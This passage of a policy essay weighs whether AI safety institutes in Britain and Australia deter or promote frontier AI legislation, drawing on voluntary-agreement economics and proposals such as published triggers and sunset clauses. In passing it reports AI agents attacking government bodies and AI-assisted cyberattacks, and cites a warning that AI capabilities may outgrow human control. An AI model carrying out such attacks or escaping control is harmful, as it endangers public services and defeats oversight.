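*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at the Labour conference that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law, because copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work but the training is unlikely to be a crime. Narayan's argument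 was weak, but it did not involve the institute. A minister who doesn't want a bill can find other reasons, so it is hard to believe that the institute was the decisive one.

Australia is a clearer case. The government's April 2026 reply to the Senate committee relied partly on the new institute, which could not yet have done much. A month earlier, *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) had described the institute as still recruiting staff.

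An institute might also reassure people who would otherwise demand rules. British legislators show little sign of being reassured. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister in September 2026 to back Alex Sobel's ban on superintelligence. In the Commons exchange, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds used the institute's limits to argue for regulation. She said its analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Voters who know only that the government has an AI institute may be easier to reassure.

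### Cooperating to avoid a law

Developers might also cooperate with an institute so that the government sees no need to compel them. Economists have studied such bargains in environmental policy, where companies often agree to pollute less than the law allows. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and a companion article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli modelled a negotiation between a regulator and a polluter. If the two fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with probability p.

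Suppose the law would cost the company £100 million and p is 0.6. The company expects to lose £60 million without an agreement, so it will accept any agreement that costs less. If p falls to 0.2, it will accept only an agreement that costs less than £20 million. The regulator likewise weighs the benefits, and when p is 0.6 it rejects any agreement worth less to the public than a 60% chance of the law.

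Segerson and Miceli show that with a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of passing, and the company agrees to do 60% of what the law would require. The first measures usually cost the least and prevent the most harm, so the company pays less than 60% of the cost of full compliance and the public gets more than 60% of the benefit. Both sides do better than they would, on average, by waiting to see whether the law passes.

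In this model the law never passes, and the public can be better off as a result. How much better depends on p, because a more likely law makes the company offer more. Segerson and Miceli find that if p is high enough, the company may do as much as would be ideal for society. For an AI institute, this means that being ready to regulate can be useful even if the state never does. Developers have more reason to cooperate with a government that could write and enforce a competent law next year. Ministers weaken that reason if they make it clear that they will not legislate.

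*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the public a more active part. Citizens can campaign for a law, but campaigning is expensive, and companies act first. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and a campaign would cost them 30. If companies voluntarily provide 75 of the benefit, a campaign could gain only another 25, so nobody starts one. If a campaign cost 80, companies could prevent it by providing just over 20. Companies can therefore avoid a law more cheaply when citizens are badly organised.

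The economists tested part of this on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where membership had grown. This supports the claim that the threat of regulation leads companies to make voluntary efforts, but it is less direct evidence that those efforts prevented a law.

### Whether the models fit AI

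The favorable results depend on assumptions that only partly hold for AI developers. The most important is that voluntary efforts last. A company that has fitted a filter to a chimney is unlikely to remove it once campaigners stop pressing, but an AI company can stop sharing models with an institute at any time. If developers' cooperation removes the threat of a law, they have less reason to keep cooperating.

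Citizens and regulators must also be able to see what companies have done. A law that Congress passed in 1986 required American chemical companies to report their toxic emissions. According to Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, the reports embarrassed large emitters such as Dow and DuPont, which then began to cut emissions voluntarily. An AI institute can supply some similar information, but only about the models it sees and the results it publishes.

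When several companies are involved, each may leave it to the others to prevent a law. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding makes an agreement less likely. A careful developer also gains little from cooperating if a careless competitor can bring about the law anyway. Dodds's question illustrates this problem, since she cited one company's chatbot as a reason to review an approach that covers them all.

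Companies can also reduce p directly by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models this, with a green group and a polluters' group competing to influence the legislature. In the model, an agreement still emerges and is more efficient than the law it replaces, so lobbying alone does not overturn the favourable result.

The institute went on testing new models after the British government repeatedly delayed its bill in 2025, and the main interruption, in September 2026, came at the request of the American government. If British developers were cooperating to avoid a law, the delays should have made them less helpful. They may have thought the bill would return, but they probably also had other reasons to cooperate, such as free testing by experts.

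### When a voluntary scheme follows a failed law

Lyon and Maxwell suggest that the usual account may reverse cause and effect. Governments often set up voluntary schemes because they could not pass a law.

Their main example is American climate policy in 1993. President Clinton proposed a tax on energy, and a coalition of about 1,400 lobby groups campaigned against it. The White House dropped the tax that summer. In October it published a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes to return greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. The country missed the target. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that they typically used voluntary agreements when they had no legal authority to act, and none of them named the threat of regulation as important. Johnson & Johnson joined several of the programmes, mainly for benefits such as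 technical advice and free software.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the regulator first proposes a tax. The more the tax would cost industry, the less likely Congress is to pass it. If Congress rejects it, the regulator offers subsidies to companies that clean up voluntarily. In a country where these taxes would cost industry a lot, an observer would see many voluntary schemes and few laws, and might wrongly conclude that the schemes were preventing the laws.

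In late 2025, the Australian government announced its institute a week before the plan that dropped the guardrails. Bello y Villarino and Fraser point out that the guardrails were abandoned around the start of Donald Trump's second presidency, so American politics may explain both the missing law and the choice of an advisory body. They write that Britain turned to technical safeguards because it was "incapable of deciding what to do". This explains the British institute's later role better than its origins. The Conservatives founded it before anyone had tried to pass a frontier AI law, but it remained the government's main safeguard after Labour put off its bill.

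### How an institute can bring a law closer

An institute can make legislation more likely by telling politicians about a danger they would otherwise miss or ignore. The best British example is the letter the institute's directors sent to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, on 29 November 2026. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. Though highly uncertain, they believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

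Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and had the institute publish it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his response. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. At home, the government would pass the cyber bill and add a commitment to review whether it should cover government services. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

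The letter clearly influenced how the prime minister described the danger, but it did not lead him to propose requiring developers to submit models for testing. Six days later his business secretary rejected such a requirement. The institute had warned of the danger and had also become part of the voluntary response to it.

Burnham had more than the letter to consider. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He had already discussed AI's progress with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. In the transcript Byrne published, Byrne asks about AI systems improving AI before Burnham mentions the letter. Byrne's committee had published its report on AI safety 12 days earlier.

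An institute can also help officials draft rules that would work. In his speech on the day he announced the October package, Narayan said the institute would publish an initial view of where technical standards most needed progress. It is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. If governments adopt these standards in law, the institute will have contributed directly to regulation. For now the proposals are material for discussion, and a bill would also need an enforcer, penalties and a definition of the companies it covers.

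Legislators may be more willing to create a power if they know that someone can use it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from the institute before it said that British law lacked, among other things, powers to obtain models and independent checks on companies' safety claims. MPs would find it harder to ask for these if no public body could test a frontier model. This is an inference from what the committee asked for, and former employees' warnings about their companies may have influenced the committee more.

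### Policy windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon, offers an explanation of why laws often follow incidents. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems compete for politicians' attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. A law becomes possible when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or a change of government can open a window, but it usually closes soon because attention moves elsewhere or people decide the government has dealt with the problem.

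An incident can also make voluntary measures insufficient to prevent a campaign in Maxwell and colleagues' model, because campaigns are easier to organise when newspapers are already covering the danger. But drafting a good law takes much longer than the few weeks that the coverage lasts, so politicians tend to use an existing proposal, even if it was written for a somewhat different problem.

Kingdon's account fits Australia well. When the Medicare portal breach became public, the government already had a bill on the way and could borrow from the guardrails it had abandoned. On this account, the earlier work on the guardrails did more than the institute to make a law likely.

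In Britain, the pressure built in September 2026. Breese attributes this partly to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and to reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The government had no frontier AI bill ready, so it used the cyber bill, which was designed to protect essential services. If the institute had kept a technical draft of a frontier AI law up to date, ministers could have chosen to use that instead.

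Kingdon's theory explains laws better than it predicts them. Almost any law follows some political change or alarming event, which is easy to call a window afterwards. Burnham told MPs that November had more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. That may have opened a window for a frontier AI law, but this will be clear only if one passes.

### Cause and coincidence

Comparing Britain with Australia cannot show whether institutes hinder regulation, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Britain has the stronger institute but no regulator for frontier AI, while Australia's government announced one when its institute was still very small. But Australia also suffered a breach of a government health portal, had a bill on the way, and could bargain with companies that wanted to build data centres there.

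Changes within each country are a little more informative. Britain had its institute both when Labour promised a law in 2024 and when it put the law off in 2025. The institute's existence alone cannot explain the change, though ministers could have come to rely on it more as it grew. Australia's institute was also in place both when the government preferred to rely on existing laws and when it announced a regulator.

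Countries with an institute can still pass AI laws. South Korea and Japan each have both an institute and an AI law, and Bello y Villarino and Fraser list these laws among several new ones in Asia. Better evidence about Britain would come from advice to ministers, such as a memo arguing that the institute made a bill unnecessary or a draft clause written by its staff, but governments usually keep such papers private.

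On the public evidence, ministers use the institute to deflect demands for a law, but this has probably had less effect than growth policy or American pressure. The institute's warnings have made AI risk more prominent but have not yet produced binding rules on the most capable models. Nothing suggests that an institute has cut either government's willingness to regulate by more than half. It is also hard to argue that either institute has raised that willingness enough for the state to rely on it, which is the reason to consider binding the state in advance.

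### Ways to bind a government to its option

An **enabling power** lets a government make rules later without needing more parliamentary time for a new law. Bello y Villarino and Fraser report that several governments in Australia's region are passing AI laws mainly to give themselves such powers. This weakens scrutiny, because parliament approves the power before it knows what the rules will be. A government can still avoid regulating by never making the rules, and it can even use the power as a new excuse. When the MP asked Narayan about voluntary commitments, one of his answers was that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allowed ministers to bring unregulated chatbots within its rules on illegal content.

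Under a **published trigger**, the government might promise to introduce a bill within six months if the institute finds that a model can carry out a specified cyberattack unaided. This borrows the if-then idea from Winter and Bullock, and makes it harder for ministers to claim that the need to act has not yet arisen. But tests go out of date, and a trigger written around an old danger may miss a new one. Developers may also become more guarded with the institute once its findings have legal consequences. Ministers who want to avoid acting can still revise the threshold, delay the test or dispute the result.

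The wording of a trigger matters a great deal. In the November letter, the institute reported evidence that AI was accelerating the development of AI. The letter would have activated a trigger based on such evidence, but not one that required the institute to be confident that control was failing, because the directors described themselves as highly uncertain.

A legislative deadline set when the institute is founded prevents indefinite delay. If the UK had set a three-year deadline in November 2023, the government would have had to bring a bill to parliament by November 2026. But the deadline might fall before anyone knew enough to write a good law, or during an unrelated crisis. Ministers could comply with a nearly empty bill, and a later parliament could repeal the deadline. A promise made outside the law is weaker still. In 2024, Peter Kyle promised a bill within a year, and the government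 missed the date. Burnham's commitment to review the cyber bill's coverage of government services obliges ministers to consider changing it, but they could decide against doing so.

A law with an expiry date (a sunset clause) protects the public while the state learns, and limits the damage if the law turns out to be unnecessary. But companies must pay to comply from the beginning, and the regulator may struggle to recruit staff if it could soon close. A government can evade the law by underfunding the regulator or by letting the rules lapse when few people are watching. It can also renew a useless law out of habit.

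The worked example shows what such a law has to achieve. Let r be the probability that parliament renews it if the risk proves serious, and assume that it always lapses if the risk proves benign. The expected costs are

waiting: 36 − 25.5q

law with an expiry date: 45 − 25.5r

The temporary law is better only if r exceeds q by more than about 0.35. If parliament would pass a new law with probability 0.5, the probability of renewing an existing one must be above about 0.85 for the temporary law to be better. Renewal is probably easier than passing a new law, because the regulator already exists and companies have already paid to comply. But it still needs a vote, and companies that dislike the rules know when to lobby against them, so an expiry date makes good laws easier to lose as well as bad ones.

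These devices work better together, because an enabling power saves time and a trigger sets when to use it. Parliament could require ministers, within 90 days of a specified finding by the institute, either to make regulations or to ask the Commons to approve their reasons for not doing so. The institute would need enough legal independence to publish the finding without a minister's permission. A government with a large majority could still win the vote and do nothing, but its MPs would have to vote for inaction after reading the finding.
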